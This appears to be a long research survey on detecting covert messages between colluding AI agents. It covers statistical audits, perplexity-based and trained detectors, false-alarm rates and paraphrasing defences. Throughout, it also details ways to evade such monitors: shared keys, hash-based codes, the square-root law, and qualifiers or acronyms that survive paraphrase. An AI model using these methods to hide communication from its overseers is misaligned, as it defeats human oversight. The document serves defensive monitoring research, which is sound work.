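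For agent transcripts, the simplest way to measure the noise is a permutation test, which shuffles the pairings between messages and secrets. The auditor leaves the 40 messages as they are, randomly reassigns the 20 "hold" and 20 "lower" labels, and recalculates the mutual information. Shuffling breaks any link between wording and secret but keeps the numbers of greetings and of each label the same. In the greeting example, only about one shuffle in 300,000 would give a result as strong as the real one.

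A computer might need millions of shuffles to estimate such a small probability. Even a p-value low enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 features requires about 20,000. A faster method is to score all 1,000 features after each shuffle and record only the highest score. If the highest score from the unshuffled data exceeds 99% of the recorded scores, the corrected p-value is about 0.01, and a few hundred shuffles are enough to show this. This method also accounts for overlapping features, such as "opens with a greeting" and "opens with H", which the Bonferroni correction treats as though they were separate chances to be wrong.

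Features with many possible values need much more data. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues found that an estimate is accurate only if there are significantly more samples than the number of secrets multiplied by the number of possible observations. The greeting table has 40 messages for four cells. If the feature were the exact opening word, and each of the 40 messages opened with a different word, the estimate would be a full bit even if the choice of word were unrelated to the secret, because each word would occur with only one secret. The auditor would do better to group the words into a few classes.

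Shuffling also assumes that the messages are interchangeable, which they often aren't in a conversation. Suppose agents greet each other mostly in the morning, and prices tend to fall in the afternoon. Greetings will then be correlated with "hold" even if nobody is hiding anything. One solution is to collect many runs and shuffle labels only among messages from the same hour. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that played a guessing game over many rounds. They estimated their margins of error by resampling whole games rather than single rounds.

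### What the secret adds

An experiment by Pandey and colleagues shows how much difference it can make when the auditor knows the secret. A small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read incident records and wrote short messages about them. A fixed program used these messages to route each incident to one of 16 places. Each record also contained a private bit that the program didn't need. The honest sender passed on whatever the model wrote. A tampered sender sampled up to 16 messages from the same model and sent the first one that a code mapped to the private bit.

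The code was one bit of a SHA-256 hash, a scrambled number that a standard formula computes from the exact text. Changing a comma has about a 50% chance of flipping the bit. Anyone who knew the code could recover the private bit in all 8,192 test rounds. The share of incidents sent to the right place fell only from 98.9% to 98.6%.

Pandey and colleagues evaluated detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random coded sample as more suspicious than a random honest one. General-purpose detectors, which used the structure, characters or predictability of single messages, scored between 0.49 and 0.50, where guessing gives 0.5. A detector given both the code and the true private bits scored 1.000 on batches of 16 messages. It caught every coded batch and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the honest ones.

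A more careful sender, designed to match the overall distribution of honest messages, still conveyed the private bit 97.7% of the time. Against this sender, no detector without the true bits scored above 0.54, even one that knew how the original tampered sender chose its messages. The detector with the true bits still scored 1.000, because honest messages rarely match the private bits many times in a row. Each has about a 50% chance of matching under the code, so 16 in a row would all match only about once in 65,536 tries.

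But that detector already had the code. An auditor with only the secrets would have to think to test that particular hash bit, out of endless formulas a sender could use. The auditor could also train a program to predict the secret from the whole message, which might find codes that nobody thought to list, but it would presumably fail on a hash because two nearly identical messages can have unrelated hash bits. A known-plaintext test that finds nothing therefore rules out only the features it tested.

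The auditor also has to be able to trust the record of which secret goes with which message. An attacker who has tampered with an assistant may be able to falsify its record of what it knew. When the secret is a patient's diagnosis, the audit itself exposes it to the auditor.

### Planting secrets

The auditor can avoid some of these problems by choosing the secrets. In the health-records case, the auditor could give the assistant a fictional patient and toss a coin to decide whether the record contains the diagnosis. After a few hundred repetitions, the auditor compares the messages sent when the record contained the diagnosis with those sent when it didn't. This is a chosen-plaintext test. As in gardening, the auditor arranges for the sender to have something known to report.

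Tossing a coin also deals with the problem of mornings and afternoons. The result doesn't depend on the hour, the state of the market or anything the partner said earlier, so none of these can produce a systematic difference between the groups. If the wording still differs reliably, the planted secret is the cause. That conclusion is harder to draw from a transcript of ordinary use, where other circumstances usually vary along with the secret.

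Repetitions are easy to run, so the auditor can find weak codes too. Suppose again that there are 1,000 features and that honest agents use a greeting half the time. With 100 messages for each secret, a split of 65 greetings to 35 would remain significant after the Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 for each, a split of 550 to 450 would be enough, even though a code that weak reveals less than a hundredth of a bit per message.

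*MicroWalk* (2018) applies the same idea to finding leaks in software. The tool runs a program on random test inputs, records its internal state at each point, and calculates the mutual information between the inputs and each recorded state. This shows where the program leaks and how much. An auditor of agents could similarly plant a secret at the start of a conversation and test each later message separately to see when the wording starts to depend on the secret.

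It is hard to choose a good secret to plant in an agent's notes. A random colour is harmless, and an honest agent has no reason to let it affect a message about prices. But colluding sellers have no reason to pass on a colour either, so an auditor who plants only colours could miss their code for prices. A fake instruction to hold or lower a price is more likely to trigger the code, but also more likely to change honest messages. Testing both kinds of secret would be sensible.

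The auditor also has to test the system as deployed. In Pandey and colleagues' experiment, the tampered sender leaked secrets by controlling how the software picked among the model's outputs. If the auditor copied the model into a clean laboratory set-up and planted secrets there, the leak would disappear.

### When the auditor has only outcomes

An auditor who doesn't run the agents usually can't see or plant their secrets. On a procurement platform, for example, agents from rival suppliers might secretly agree on who should win each contract. The platform's operator doesn't know what they agreed, but learns who won and can use that as a substitute for the secret.

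*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* proposes a test of this kind. The test records an agent's output and an outcome, such as the winner, for each run, and a neural network estimates the mutual information between them across many runs. A separate test shuffles which agent is which. If the agents are interchangeable and aren't colluding, their identities shouldn't affect the score. This second test subtracts the average shuffled score from the real score and divides by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. If the real score were 0.30 bits and the shuffled ones averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05 (invented numbers), the result would be 5, far more than chance would normally produce. The paper's accuracy figures are placeholders for experiments that haven't been run, so they don't show that the design works.

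The paper compares its proposal with an earlier detector, "Audit the Whisper", which also uses mutual information across runs and needs only the agents' visible behaviour. According to the paper, the earlier work tested its detector in settings without tools and against senders that could change their code only within one family. A sender that could switch from wording to the timing of its messages, for example, would be harder to detect.

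An auditor can also ignore the messages and compare the agents' actions. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) used the mutual information between players' actions to detect different degrees of collusion in repeated games of rock paper scissors, then extended the method to poker. In rock paper scissors, two players who choose randomly and independently have zero mutual information. If one player always matches the other's random choice, their mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

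Mutual information between messages and outcomes or actions is weaker evidence of a hidden message than mutual information between messages and a known secret. Two sellers may both raise their prices because a rival has run out of stock, and a supplier that writes enthusiastic messages may also be the one that bids low and wins. In both cases the mutual information would be real even though the messages contained no code.

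### Honest messages also depend on secrets

An auditor who knows the secret can test whether an agent's wording depends on it, but an honest agent's wording may depend on it too. A seller that wants to hold its price will tend to write about strong demand, and one that wants to lower it will tend to write about slow trading. With enough data, a test would correctly find that the word "slow" predicts an intention to lower the price, even though neither seller is hiding a message.

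Pandey and colleagues measured this effect in their honest sender. They told the model not to disclose the administrative details in each record, one of which determined the private bit, but 18.8% of its messages still included at least one of those details. They estimated that the full output carried 0.26 bits of information about the private bit. When they asked the model for the details, the figures rose to 61.1% and 0.74 bits. The 0.46 bits in the greeting example falls between these two estimates, so an auditor can't tell from the size of a leak whether the agent is using a code.

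The auditor therefore needs to know how strongly an honest agent's wording would depend on the same secret. If a trusted agent with the same task and the same planted secrets shows the same link, there is less reason to suspect a code. The auditor can also compare only messages written in the same public circumstances, such as those sent when demand was strong. This should weaken a link between "slow" and "lower", but a link between greetings and "lower" would still need explaining. If the secret is a medical record, though, an accidental leak may matter as much as a deliberate one.

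### Too many possible secrets

An agent's prompt and memory may contain dozens of private facts, and the auditor may not know which ones the agent would hide. Testing 1,000 features against 50 facts requires 50,000 tests. The p-value for the greeting table would then rise to about 0.1 after the Bonferroni correction, so 40 turns would no longer be enough. At the same rates, 60 turns would lower the corrected p-value to about 0.0003. A wider search therefore needs fairly few extra turns if the code is strong and the agent keeps using it.

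The auditor can't list some secrets because they may not appear in the agent's notes. For example, the agent might pass on something it worked out for itself, or its intention to disobey an instruction. A secret that never changes is also a problem, because mutual information measures how two things vary together. If an assistant serves one patient with one diagnosis, the auditor has to compare it with assistants that serve other patients, or plant a different diagnosis.

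### Codes that change between runs

Agents can also arrive at different codes in different runs. In the guessing game that Dineen and colleagues studied, the sender knew a private value, one of four possible, and the receiver tried to guess it from ordinary sentences about a public report. Nobody gave the agents a code. By the end of one set of games, the receiver was right about 65% of the time when it could remember its own game, but only 33% when it had the history of another game. Random guessing would give 25%, so most of what the agents had learned didn't carry over to another game.

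An auditor who pools such runs may cancel out the evidence. If a greeting means "hold" in half the runs and "lower" in the other half, the combined table will show greetings equally often with both, and the mutual information will be zero. The auditor should calculate mutual information separately for each run and add up the results. Mutual information is never negative, so runs with opposite codes can't cancel each other in the sum. The auditor must also keep the shuffling within each run.

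A short run is still weak evidence by itself. In a run with nine messages, five for "hold" and four for "lower", greetings would match the messages perfectly by chance with a probability of 1 in 126. That is not significant after correcting for 1,000 features. But three such runs, each with a perfect match, have a combined probability of about one in two million, which is still strong evidence after the correction, even if the greeting means something different each time. Combining runs only works if the agents keep using greetings. If they switch to a new feature in every run, the auditor has to find each code from a single run.

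Dineen and colleagues also found that known secrets can help an outsider read old messages. After each game, they used its final messages and true values to work out which value each sentence had come to represent. They applied this codebook to messages from round four, and it identified the private value 9.7 percentage points more often than the receiver had at the time (95% interval 2.3 to 17.7). Some of the messages apparently distinguished the values before the receiver had learned to read them. An auditor could use this method on an old transcript but not during a live exchange, because it requires the later messages.

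### A key can hide the link

Two agents that share a key can defeat the test even if the auditor knows every secret. Suppose both agents hold the same list of random coin tosses, one for each message. A greeting means "hold" if the toss is heads and "lower" if it is tails. The sender will then open about half of its "hold" messages and half of its "lower" messages with a greeting, so the mutual information between greeting and secret is zero. The receiver looks up the toss to read the message.

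Pandey and colleagues show that their tampered sender can use the same trick, combining the private bit with a fresh key bit before choosing a message so that the hash matches the combination instead of the private bit. As long as an honest message is equally likely to have either hash value, comparing the messages with the true private bits reveals nothing. Planting secrets doesn't help either, because the agent chooses its words the same way whatever the auditor plants.

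The auditor can restore the test by finding the key, which may be in the agents' notes or in a file that both can open. If the auditor then sorts the messages by both secret and coin toss, the greetings will match the groups again. If the agents keep repeating a short list of tosses, the auditor can sort the messages into columns, as with a Vigenère cipher, and test each column against the secret. This column method doesn't work if the agents use a fresh toss for every message.

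## Can statistics show that a text hides something without decoding it?

An auditor who knows neither the secret nor the code can still check whether a message looks like the agent's normal writing. Researchers have searched photographs for hidden messages this way since the 1990s, and one of their earliest tests shows how to detect a payload without reading it.

A black-and-white digital photograph stores the brightness of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. A simple way to hide a message is to replace the last binary digit of each number with one bit of the message, which changes the brightness by at most one step. A pixel with the value 100 or 101 then becomes 100 if the bit is 0 and 101 if it is 1. If the photograph has 600 pixels with the value 100 and 400 with the value 101, it ends up with about 500 of each, because an encrypted message contains about as many ones as zeros. The counts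 of 102 and 103, and of every other such pair, even out in the same way.

In 1999, Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann used the chi-square test to look for this balance between paired values. In the untouched photograph, the values 100 and 101 contribute 2 × 100²/500 = 40 to the total, far more than chance would produce if both were equally common. If the counts after hiding are 508 and 492, they contribute only 0.26. A low total looks suspicious here because few natural photographs are so evenly balanced throughout.

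The test is less useful against a small payload scattered across the picture. If the sender uses only a tenth of the pixels, the counts become roughly 590 and 410, which wouldn't look odd in an ordinary photograph. RS analysis, which Jessica Fridrich, Miroslav Goljan and Rui Du published in 2001, works better in such cases. It flips last digits in small groups of neighbouring pixels, measures how this changes their smoothness, and uses the result to estimate how much of the picture carries a payload.

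### Two explanations for the same text

With text, the auditor also has two hypotheses to compare. Under H₀ the agent wrote normally, so the message x comes from the cover distribution P₀. Under H₁ the message carries a payload, so it comes from whatever distribution P₁ the hiding method produces. If the auditor can calculate both probabilities, the best score is the log-likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = log₂ [P₁(x) / P₀(x)]

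Each positive bit in the score doubles the odds of a payload, and each negative bit halves them. The auditor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false-positive rate detects a larger share of the coded messages.

Language models make P₀ fairly easy to calculate. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). The probability of a message is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-likelihood ratio is a sum with one term per token.

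In an invented example, a seller's model can continue "Trading has been" with any of four words. A crude sender uses the words to stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, which makes the four words equally common.

| Next word | Probability in honest text | Probability in coded text | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 60% | 25% | −1.26 |
| quiet | 20% | 25% | +0.32 |
| thin | 15% | 25% | +0.74 |
| patchy | 5% | 25% | +2.32 |

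A coded word scores +0.53 bits on average and an honest one −0.47. After 20 such word choices, a coded text would typically favour H₁ by about 1,500 to 1. A real text would need more than 20 words to reach those odds, because the model often has almost no choice about the next word, and words like that add almost nothing to the score.

### Perplexity

The auditor usually can't calculate P₁, because that requires knowing the hiding method, so many detectors measure only how predictable the text is to a language model. The surprise of a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits, and perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise. In the example, honest words have an average surprise of 1.53 bits and a perplexity of 2.9, as if the model were choosing among about three equally likely words. Coded words have a perplexity of 5.8.

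Hidden messages don't always raise perplexity. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured an average perplexity of 254 for film reviews written by people. Reviews that a model wrote with arithmetic coding, which uses the payload to pick words at close to their normal rates, averaged 262. Reviews written with Huffman coding, which gives likelier words shorter codes, averaged only 119, probably because the method first discarded the unlikely words. A detector that flagged only high perplexity would have missed the Huffman-coded reviews.

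How much the surprise varies from word to word can be another clue. Ordinary writing mixes very predictable words with a few unexpected ones. A sender who avoided both could keep the perplexity normal, but the text's predictability would be suspiciously even. More generally, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2021, *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis*) found that innocent and coded texts differed significantly in the probabilities of individual words, and that a classifier did better if it started from a network already trained to predict text.

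Text on some subjects is harder to predict than text on others, whether or not it hides anything. A score called Binoculars corrects for this by dividing a text's average surprise by the surprise expected from the predictions of a second, closely related model. In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, Shportko (2026) tested the score on 300 passages in which Claude Sonnet 4 had rewritten each sentence to suggest one of eight colours, so that each sentence carried three bits. To suggest red, for example, the model changed "months of effort" to "months of bloodshed and effort".

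The coded passages had an average score of 1.65, against 1.34 after another model had paraphrased them. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million experiments, but the paraphrase scored lower than the coded passage in only 63% of the pairs. For a single passage, the score is therefore only slightly better than chance. Some of the difference may also come from the paraphrasing itself, because the experiment compared coded text with paraphrases rather than with the original uncoded text.

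Shportko gives a proof that any rewrite that keeps a text's meaning and adds a payload must be more complex than the original. But the proof assumes that anyone who knows the meaning could reconstruct either version with a fixed amount of extra information. This assumption limits the payload to a fixed number of bits, so the result has little bearing on long payloads.

### Detectors trained on examples

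Most researchers label a large number of innocent and coded texts and train a neural network on them to produce a score, instead of choosing a formula. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists 60 such detectors, only five of which can use large language models. Researchers tested 46 of the 60 on a 2009 collection of tweets, 43 on a 2011 collection of film reviews and 31 on a 2017 collection of news articles. According to the survey, no other benchmarks are in wide use.

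Bai and colleagues trained Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, to detect hidden messages by adjusting less than 0.1% of its parameters. It correctly classified 89% of a set of film reviews, half of which contained messages hidden by arithmetic coding. The best older detector was right on 74%, and Llama without the training did little better than guessing. The trained models were much more accurate on longer texts. They were right less than 80% of the time on texts under ten tokens, where their false alarms included a tweet that read "Yay", but at least 90% of the time above 20 tokens and every time above 70.

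The size of the payload also affects detection accuracy. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, reached 92% to 99% accuracy on an older hiding method that carried five bits per word. On text from a newer method based on a large language model, which carried one or two bits per word, accuracy was 69% to 84%. In one setting, accuracy rose from 71% to 84% when the payload went from one bit per word to two.

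The detectors are probably worse at finding hidden messages than these figures suggest. In the usual set-up, people wrote the innocent texts and a language model wrote the coded ones, so a detector can score well by recognising machine writing. One of Bai and colleagues' results suggests that theirs did. They tested a detector on Discop, a method that hides messages without changing the model's word probabilities, so its output should be indistinguishable from the same model's ordinary output. The detector still flagged 761 of 999 Discop texts, but only 53 of 1,000 human film reviews. It can hardly have found traces of the hidden messages, so it was presumably reacting to the model's style.

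Such a detector would be of little use to an auditor of AI agents, because a model writes all of their messages, whether or not they hide anything. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) tested another method that preserves the model's probabilities and found that trained detectors did no better than guessing. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) compared coded and clean answers from the same models. At a threshold that flagged one of 104 clean answers, their detector caught 51 of 104 messages coded in the ranking of likely tokens but only one of 104 coded in synonyms.

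### Unfamiliar codes and topics

Detectors also lose accuracy when the text they check differs from the text they were trained on, a problem called cover-source mismatch. Bai and colleagues' Llama detector lost almost no accuracy when they trained it on arithmetic coding and tested it on another method that also stays close to the language model's probabilities. It lost much more when they trained it on one kind of text (tweets, film reviews or news) and tested it on another. Topic and style mattered more than the encoding in that experiment, but the two encodings were statistically very similar. The sellers' code, which changes only the opening letter, would differ from them much more.

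Detectors can be less accurate when the coded texts vary, even if they were trained on every kind. When Tang and colleagues mixed texts with different payload rates, detection accuracy on the newer method fell to about 67%.

Results for images and video are starker. In *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026), leading image detectors scored 50%, the same as guessing, when the test pictures came from a different collection. The paper's own detector scored higher, at least 76.55% across several hiding methods. *H.265/HEVC Video Steganalysis Based on CU Block Structure Gradients and IPM Mapping* (2026) changed the video resolution and the hiding method, and two of the existing detectors scored close to guessing in most cases.

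An agent may discuss grain prices in the morning and software faults in the afternoon, so an auditor should expect constant mismatch. The obvious remedy is to train the detector on messages from the same agents doing the same work, but this requires some messages that the auditor knows are innocent.

### Who can say which messages are innocent?

Nobody has certified a set of messages from deployed agents as free of hidden content. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that the usual approach is circular, because to collect examples with no hidden content, the auditor must already be able to tell which texts hide something. Their argument is about the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but it applies equally well to messages between agents.

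Anwar and colleagues also rule out using a baseline from another model, because models differ too much. Asking a language model to look for suspicious text doesn't avoid the problem either, because coded text can look normal and strange wording can be a harmless result of training. They propose comparing how much a message helps its receiver with how much it helps an outsider, which doesn't require examples of text known to contain no hidden messages.

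The most promising way to get a baseline is to run the model again in conditions where a code would be useless. The auditor gives the same model the same task but removes private notes, leaves it no secret to pass on, and replaces its usual partner with an unfamiliar one. If the two sets of runs differ only in the opportunity to communicate secretly, a reliable difference in the writing is evidence that the agents are using that opportunity, even if no one can certify that the baseline messages are innocent.

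If some control runs contain the code, the detector will miss real cases. Suppose that 5% of the control messages are coded and that coded messages always score higher than innocent ones. The top 1% of control messages are then the highest-scoring fifth of the coded ones, so an auditor who sets the threshold to flag that 1% will catch only a fifth of the coded messages in use.

If the control runs are innocent but differ from normal use in some other way, the auditor will accuse innocent agents. Private jargon or a software update can be enough. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) gives proofs that a model can hide large payloads while its perplexity and KL divergence shift no more than they would after ordinary fine-tuning (additional training for a particular purpose). So an auditor who compares a model with its previous version can't infer much from a moderate shift.

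A capable model might also realise it is being tested and behave differently. Control runs therefore address the objection well when the code depends on something that only the pair knows and that the auditor can remove, but poorly when the code is in the model's parameters, because the control messages will then contain it too.

### A proposal with five signals

Mohamed Chahine Ghanem's *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (August 2026) includes control runs in its design. Its detector combines five signals: mutual information, the test that shuffles the agents' identities, how much the words and short phrases differ from a model of normal messages in the same context, patterns in the timing of messages, and patterns in the order and content of tool calls.

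Ghanem chose the signals to cover different ways of hiding a message. If seller A posted at even minutes to mean "hold" and at odd minutes to mean "lower", its wording would be normal but its timing might not be. To avoid detection, agents would have to keep all five signals normal at once, which should limit how much they can send.

A trained classifier combines the five signals into one score, and the control runs set the threshold. With 999 control runs, for example, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would be the tenth-highest score. A new innocent run that resembles the controls has a 1% chance of ranking among the top ten of the 1,000, however the scores are distributed. For a rate of 0.1%, the paper's other target, the threshold would be the highest control score, and guaranteeing that rate takes at least 999 controls.

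The paper also sets out a demanding test in which agents bid for contracts, review grant proposals or check each other's software, and some have an incentive to collude. Another program revises these agents' secret code for up to eight rounds, searching for versions that lower the detector's score but still deliver the hidden message. The code can hide messages in wording, sentence structure, choice of content, formatting, timing or tool calls.

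The detection rates in the August version are placeholders, so nobody can yet say whether the five signals work better together than one of them alone.

The design is also hard to carry out, because an operator who can't see inside other companies' agents can't easily rerun them with the incentive to collude removed. The operator could ask suppliers to take part in test auctions, or use its own agents as stand-ins, but the stand-ins might write differently from the agents under suspicion.

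### A thousand false alarms

Even a well-calibrated detector can be nearly useless if hidden messages are rare. For example, a company's agents might send 100,000 messages in a week, ten of which contain hidden content. A detector that catches 90% of those and has a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

The odds that a message was coded were 1 to 9,999 before the test. A coded message is 90 times as likely as an innocent one to trigger an alarm (90% against 1%), so an alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 111. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 11,000. To set a threshold that strict from control messages alone, the auditor would need at least 11,000 of them.

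Published accuracy figures don't reflect this problem because researchers usually test on equal numbers of innocent and coded texts. One of Bai and colleagues' detectors was right 81% of the time on news sentences with arithmetic coding. It caught 744 of 1,000 coded sentences and wrongly flagged 124 of 1,000 innocent ones. At those rates, the company would get about 7 true alarms and 12,400 false ones. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of the company's messages. In 2000, Axelsson made much the same point about alarms for computer break-ins.

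The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If another model only rewords the message, 1,000 unnecessary rewrites in 100,000 messages may be tolerable. If the alarm stops the agents' work or leads to an accusation against another company, the threshold has to be much higher, and the detector will miss more hidden messages.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If it also catches 90% of coded messages and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will often be wrong about the same messages, so the second test should use other evidence, such as a known secret.

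### Judging a pair instead of a message

If the same two agents use a code repeatedly, the auditor can add up the flags for each pair. Suppose the 100,000 messages come from 1,000 pairs of agents with 100 messages each, and one pair sent all ten coded messages. An innocent pair will have about one flagged message in the week, and the colluding pair about ten. If the auditor investigates every pair with at least seven flags, the chance of catching the colluders is about 99%. If false alarms occur independently, any innocent pair will reach seven flags in only about one week out of 14, whereas the same detector produced 1,000 false alarms when the auditor looked at each message separately.

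Combining scores across many messages also makes weak scores useful. In Shportko's experiment, the average difference between a coded passage and its paraphrase was about 0.3 standard deviations. If coded messages scored higher than innocent ones by that much, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 2% of them individually. The test would catch about three quarters of colluding pairs if it used the average score of 100 messages from each pair, and about 97% with 200 messages. This again assumes independent messages, and scores that roughly follow a bell curve.

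The auditor can also keep a running total of the log-likelihood ratio. Suppose that one pair in 1,000 colludes and the auditor wants 10-to-1 odds of collusion before acting. That requires about 13.3 bits of evidence. If the two sellers use their S and L code in only one hour out of ten, each message provides an average of 0.026 bits to an auditor who suspects that code. The total would reach 13.3 bits after about 500 messages, or 50 ten-hour markets.

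A detector that resets after every session loses this evidence. Ghanem expects agents to exploit this by spreading a payload over several sessions, and suggests keeping a record for each agent under a permanent identifier. That wouldn't help much where agents can freely create new identities. The auditor also may not know which pairs of agents to test. A thousand agents can form almost 500,000 pairs, and testing all of them would bring back the false alarms, so it may be better to add up the evidence for each sender first.

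Innocent messages from one pair can also resemble each other in ways that trigger the detector. If ten innocent pairs write in an unusual style that the detector flags 20% of the time, each pair will get about 20 flags in 100 messages, twice as many as the colluders. Multiplying the false-positive rate for single messages would not predict this. The auditor should therefore set the threshold for pairs using control runs of whole pairs, including some with unusual styles and long histories.

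Colluders can defeat pooling by sending more innocent messages. If a pair hides its ten coded messages among 10,000 instead of 100, the auditor should expect about 100 false flags, give or take 10, and the nine coded messages it correctly flags will not stand out. This random variation grows with the square root of the total number of messages. By the square-root law, a pair can therefore stay below the detection threshold indefinitely if its number of coded messages grows more slowly than that square root.

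## Does paraphrasing messages remove the hidden content?

Paraphrasing can remove hidden content that depends on the choice of words. A trusted model, the paraphraser, rewrites each message between AI agents, keeping its meaning, before the receiver sees it. A censor once changed "dead" to "deceased" in a telegram, which would have removed any private meaning the correspondents had given "dead". Because a paraphraser doesn't need to find or break a code, it can, unlike a detector, work on one that the auditor has never thought of.

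### Why rewriting breaks a code

Suppose seller A wants B to lower its price and signals this with the first letter of "Little trading so far". The paraphraser turns the message into "The market has been quiet". If A had wanted B to hold its price, it would have written "Slow trading so far", which means the same thing, so the paraphraser would have been just as likely to produce the same sentence. B therefore can't tell from the T at the start whether A wants it to lower its price or hold.

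A perfect paraphraser chooses new wording using only the message's meaning. If the meaning doesn't depend on the secret, the new wording can't either, and the mutual information between the secret and what the receiver reads is zero. This holds whichever feature of the wording carried the code, and whether or not the sender used a key. Paraphrasing can therefore easily destroy some codes that are very hard to detect, such as the hash code that Pandey and colleagues tested, which even a small change to the text scrambles.

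Real paraphrasers keep some of the original wording. Suppose one keeps A's opening letter 30% of the time and otherwise opens with S or L at random. B then sees the right letter 65% of the time, and each message carries about 0.07 bits instead of 1. But if A repeats the same instruction in 15 messages and B goes with the most common letter, B will be right about 89% of the time, so the sellers can still communicate, but more slowly.

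A good paraphraser therefore has to change many features at once. Anwar and colleagues wrote instructions for a paraphraser to treat every message as possibly containing a code. It must replace the sender's synonyms, sentence lengths, punctuation, capital letters, line breaks and first letters, and remove invisible characters. It must also preserve every fact, nuance, hedge and shade of tone. If the original contains "roughly 37%", the paraphrase must keep both the figure and the uncertainty.

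An honest reader would want the paraphrase to keep qualifiers such as "roughly", but keeping them lets sender A use them to hide a message. A could write "roughly 37%" to mean "hold" and "37%" to mean "lower", and a paraphraser that followed its instructions would preserve the difference.

### A trusted model that can't read the code

The paraphraser writes everything the receiver reads, so it could itself carry the code. If the auditor used another instance of the sellers' model, and the code came from their shared parameters, the paraphraser might be likely to choose the same words in the same situation and put them back without intending to help.

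In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) concluded that a paraphraser should be too weak to read the hidden information and preserve it. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite answers from the more capable GPT-4. A weaker model can do this because rewriting an answer is often easier than producing one.

A weaker model won't always be able to paraphrase safely, though. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a program that calls two functions in a row. The order might carry a hidden bit, but the paraphraser may be unable to tell whether swapping them would break the program. It might also flag a large prime number in cryptographic software as a possible hidden message, yet be unable to generate another suitable prime. Roger and Greenblatt warn that if the most capable models become far more capable than the ones people can trust, paraphrasing might damage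 the output too much to be useful.

A paraphraser can also add hidden content of its own. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training another model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even though the researchers had aggressively filtered out unfaithful paraphrases. This happened even when the text contradicted the preference. The effect came from training on the paraphrases, so it mainly matters to a company that later trains models on its agents' rewritten messages.

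### Measuring what gets through

Roger and Greenblatt also developed a way to measure how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. An encoder answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. The paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the string from the new version. GPT-4 then compares the answers with reference answers to check that neither the hiding nor the rewriting has made them worse.

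They tested paraphrasing on 256 general requests and 254 maths problems, with several ways of hiding the bits. In one, the assistant began by stating its age, a number from 0 to 63, which carries six bits. In another, it chose among 16 opening sentences, such as "Sure!", which carries four bits. They also adapted two watermarking methods, which slightly change a model's word probabilities, and asked models to hide 30-bit strings using any method. One paraphraser saw only the answer, while a second also saw the question and kept only the information relevant to it.

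To estimate the capacity of the channel, they counted how often the decoder recovered the whole string. If a string has n bits and comes through intact a fraction f of the time, and if the decoder otherwise gets one of the wrong strings at random, the capacity is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)].

The two subtracted terms together measure the receiver's remaining uncertainty. For an 8-bit string that comes through a quarter of the time,

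C = 8 − 0.25 × log₂ 4 − 0.75 × log₂(255/0.75) = 8 − 0.50 − 6.31 = 1.19 bits.

The capacity is less than 2, a quarter of 8, because the receiver can't tell which quarter of the strings are correct. The formula slightly understates the true capacity because a string with one wrong bit still carries some information. Two other approximations gave similar results.

Some of the methods could hide several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, nearly all of them conveyed less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the methods that lowered answer quality the most still conveyed more than 1 bit.

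At 3 bits per kilobyte, an agent would need about 43 kilobytes, or some 7,000 words, to leak a 128-bit encryption key. That is a useful obstacle, but it would not stop an agent from leaking a one-bit secret such as a diagnosis. The capacity is also an average. A 30-bit string that arrives intact 8% of the time has a capacity of about 2 bits too, yet a sender who kept repeating it would eventually succeed, and the receiver could recognise the right string because it turned up twice.

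Invented acronyms were especially hard to remove. A model that had to hide six characters often presented them as an abbreviation or a name, and the paraphraser couldn't be sure whether it was real. Roger and Greenblatt explain why a better paraphraser might not solve this. Suppose the colluders and the paraphraser each independently recognise a hidden n-bit message with probability q. The message gets through when the colluders recognise it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is about nq(1 − q) bits. For a 30-bit message and q = 0.9, that is still 2.7 bits. Having another model penalise suspicious-looking answers helped, but a sender that avoided such answers still got about 2 bits through.

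Paraphrasing reduced quality more on some tasks than on others. It hardly affected the maths answers. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased GPT-4's reasoning, it kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage and did better than when it wrote new reasoning with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. On the general requests, the quality score fell by 8%.

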